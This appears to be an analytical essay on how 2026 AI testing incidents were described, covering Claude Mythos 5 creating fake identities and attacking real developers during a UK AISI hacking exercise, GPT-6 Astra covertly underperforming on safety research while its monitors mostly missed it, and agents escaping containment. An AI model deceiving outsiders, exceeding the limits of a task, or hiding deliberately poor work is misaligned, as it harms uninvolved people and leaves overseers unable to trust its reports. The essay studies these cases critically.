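If all the models had been equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would have accounted for three or four of the ten runs, not nine, so the test conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the comparison is rough, because weaker models may have lacked the skill to do the same, the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly, and the nine runs were not independent, since one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI's better evidence is that the model sometimes acted this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

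In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a second analysis. AISI (2026) now described "failures of model alignment", and defined alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used harsher language, including "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026) and "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Anthropic also reported the faulty prompt, which, according to Constantin, made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

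AISI's definition fits part of its own case poorly. Nobody had told the model not to contact outsiders, so it can't have disregarded that limit. But the definition begins with acting as intended, and a tester who sets an exercise on a private network plainly doesn't intend the model to deceive a stranger.

The institute's researchers supported the charge with simulated reruns. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was worse. A simulation can't prove what a model would do to real people, but they advised testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even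 when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Poor work without an admission

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that employees had noticed GPT-6 Astra dropping approaches that worked and citing obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the items OpenAI graded when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse on the safety research.

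The term "covert underperformance" describes the behaviour without giving a cause, and OpenAI had not found the exact cause. The performance gap coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, since some of the work involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no gap.

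OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The fault is therefore easier to locate than in the hacking tests, because hiding poor work violates the Model Spec's honesty requirement, while an open refusal need not. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the hidden poor work.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it described it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, had found its tests much less useful because Astra so often recognised them as tests. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that tests might miss some bad behaviour, though not necessarily this kind.

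### Hacks, breakouts and rogue models

Most reporters covering the hacking tests made the model the subject of the headline. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* discussed whether the news was a real worry or marketing. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the AISI incident. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had "hacked three companies in first known breakout".

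"Hacked" is a fair word for Anthropic's incidents because the models entered other people's systems without permission, but it leaves out that someone had assigned them a hacking exercise. "Spree" suits AISI's findings less well because nearly all of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one model, and most were part of a single line of activity.

A breakout is an escape from containment, so the word fits only the OpenAI incident, in which agents escaped from an isolated environment before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, and AISI stated that its own incident was not an escape. A reader who sees "breakout" used for all three will think that containment failed each time, when in two of the cases there was no barrier between the model and the internet.

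TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue and hacked three organizations", and mocked the phrase "failure of operational security" as "classic corpo-speak". The company's phrase is stiff, but "rogue" is less accurate because it suggests that the models dropped their orders to pursue their own purposes, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had goals beyond the exercise. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* also used the word for the AISI incident, in which the model likewise attacked outsiders to finish its task.

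Some writers focused on the people involved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies" while running a test with the safety filters off. This is a useful correction, but it leaves out the model almost entirely, and AISI had turned on the internet access deliberately. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, had called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and found the same lessons in Anthropic's first disclosure. His reading was close to Anthropic's own at the time, before new evidence changed the company's mind.

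The articles were usually better than their headlines. Axios reported that the testers had deliberately provided internet access, and TechSpot reported that the models' usual safeguards were off. The Record wrote that an Anthropic agent had done all this "without human instruction", which is true of the deception but not of the hacking exercise. It also quoted AISI's request for "caution and nuance". Muncaster (2026) used AISI's own adjective, "unsanctioned", in the headline *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The word implies that somebody had set limits or expectations and that the models went outside them.

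### Whether "misaligned" spares the people responsible

AI companies may now be able to blame misalignment, a property of the model, as officials could once blame a malfunction. Anthropic also describes its models in terms normally used for people, such as recklessness and dishonesty. In the Robodebt lawsuit, a claim of recklessness was about officials' state of mind. Readers who see the same word applied to Mythos 5 may feel that the model is to blame.

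In Anthropic's case, the word "malfunction" did not serve as an excuse. The company's July explanation, a misconfigured test, was the easier one to give because engineers can fix a test quickly and customers never see it. Anthropic then moved to a harder explanation, that the model still behaved recklessly after its safety training, which is a defect in the product it sells. It also published the evidence against itself.

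AISI had chosen the test conditions but had not trained the model, so a finding of misalignment suggested that Anthropic was responsible. AISI could have protected itself by publishing only the October analysis, but it had already admitted its own part. It said it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In October it repeated that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

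Who avoids blame when a model is called "misaligned" therefore depends on who is using the word. The worry would be more serious if a business bought a model, gave it too much access, ignored warnings and then called the model misaligned, because that business would be in AISI's position without AISI's reasons to be candid.

These accounts leave part of the worry unanswered because they describe decisions made by organisations, hardly ever by individuals. Anthropic wrote in July that it followed a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering custom that lets staff report mistakes without fear of punishment. The custom helps companies learn and probably makes the incident reports franker, but it also makes it hard to find out who approved a prompt or dismissed a warning. Ofqual's leaders had to answer such questions from MPs within weeks. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation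 that evaluates AI, wide access to its records and employees, initially for eight weeks. METR can ask such questions, but it can't impose a penalty, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it is investigating.

### Whether "it did what it was trained to do" hides a departure

Some people distrust talk of misaligned machines and prefer to say that a model only did what its makers trained or told it to do. Constellation Research reported one such view, that the hacks would not have happened "without prompting". That is correct, and Anthropic based its July account on much the same point.

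Misread instructions explain Opus 4.7's behaviour better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carelessly assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer evidence made little difference to Mythos 5 unless it was overwhelming. In AISI's reruns, even telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

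Other models also behaved differently under the same instructions. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower figure is hard to interpret. But the prompt alone can't explain the 50-point gap.

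"Trained to do" is more ambiguous than "told to do", because training may reward something that the developers never wanted. GPT-4o's new reward encouraged flattery, which the Model Spec discouraged. If Anthropic's suspicion about faulty exercises is right, Mythos 5 departed from its developers' intentions because of how they had trained it. In such a case, a model can do what it was trained to do and still malfunction, and its developers are responsible for the training under either description. The phrase becomes evasive when it stops people from asking what the developers wanted. With Astra, for example, it would make a hidden failure to do the work sound like ordinary obedience, although no one at OpenAI had asked for secretly poor work.

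A company's description of a model's harmful behaviour can also mislead the people who have to prevent the next incident. Testers who think that models do only what they are told will only rewrite the prompt, while those who think the model is simply bad will wait for a better one and leave the current one connected to the internet.

### Questions for describing an incident

A description that avoids both mistakes has to state which specification applied, who set it, whether the model followed it, what people foresaw, and who could have stopped it. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) covers none of these. According to the rest of the headline, the model carried on even when tests flagged the risk to real people.

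| Question | The AISI incident |
|---|---|
| Which specification? | An exercise to retrieve hidden data from a private network, with an unwritten expectation that the model would leave outsiders alone |
| Who set it? | AISI wrote the exercise, including the faulty prompt, and chose the conditions; Anthropic trained the model |
| Did the model follow it? | It pursued the hidden data throughout, but by attacking people outside the exercise |
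| What did people foresee? | AISI knew that internet access carried some risk but did not expect attacks on real people; Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models |
| Who could have stopped it? | AISI, with live monitoring or a restricted connection; the maintainer did stop the worst attempt |

The dates make the last two answers harder to accept. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic halted its own hacking tests on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three of its incidents, one involving Mythos 5. The harmful runs at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's August report mentions a warning from one to the other in those days. An inquiry should ask whether either organisation warned the other.

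The headline also conflates two events. Mythos 5 attacked the real project in July, but the tests that "flagged" the danger were mostly simulated reruns that researchers carried out afterwards, when no real developer was at risk. Constantin's opening sentence, in which the model keeps attacking real people after hearing that they are real, seems to conflate them too. Arghire's (2026) headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, refers only to the July attack, but AISI had found a risk of real-world harm, not actual harm. The phrase "no mercy" suggests cruelty, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

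A more accurate headline would be "Anthropic AI targeted real developers in UK government hacking test with safeguards off", which is three words shorter than the original, at 13. The article could open by reporting that the institute had allowed internet access and given some runs a faulty prompt, that the model invented people to get malicious code approved, and that a maintainer refused it. The reruns belong in a later paragraph, described as simulations.
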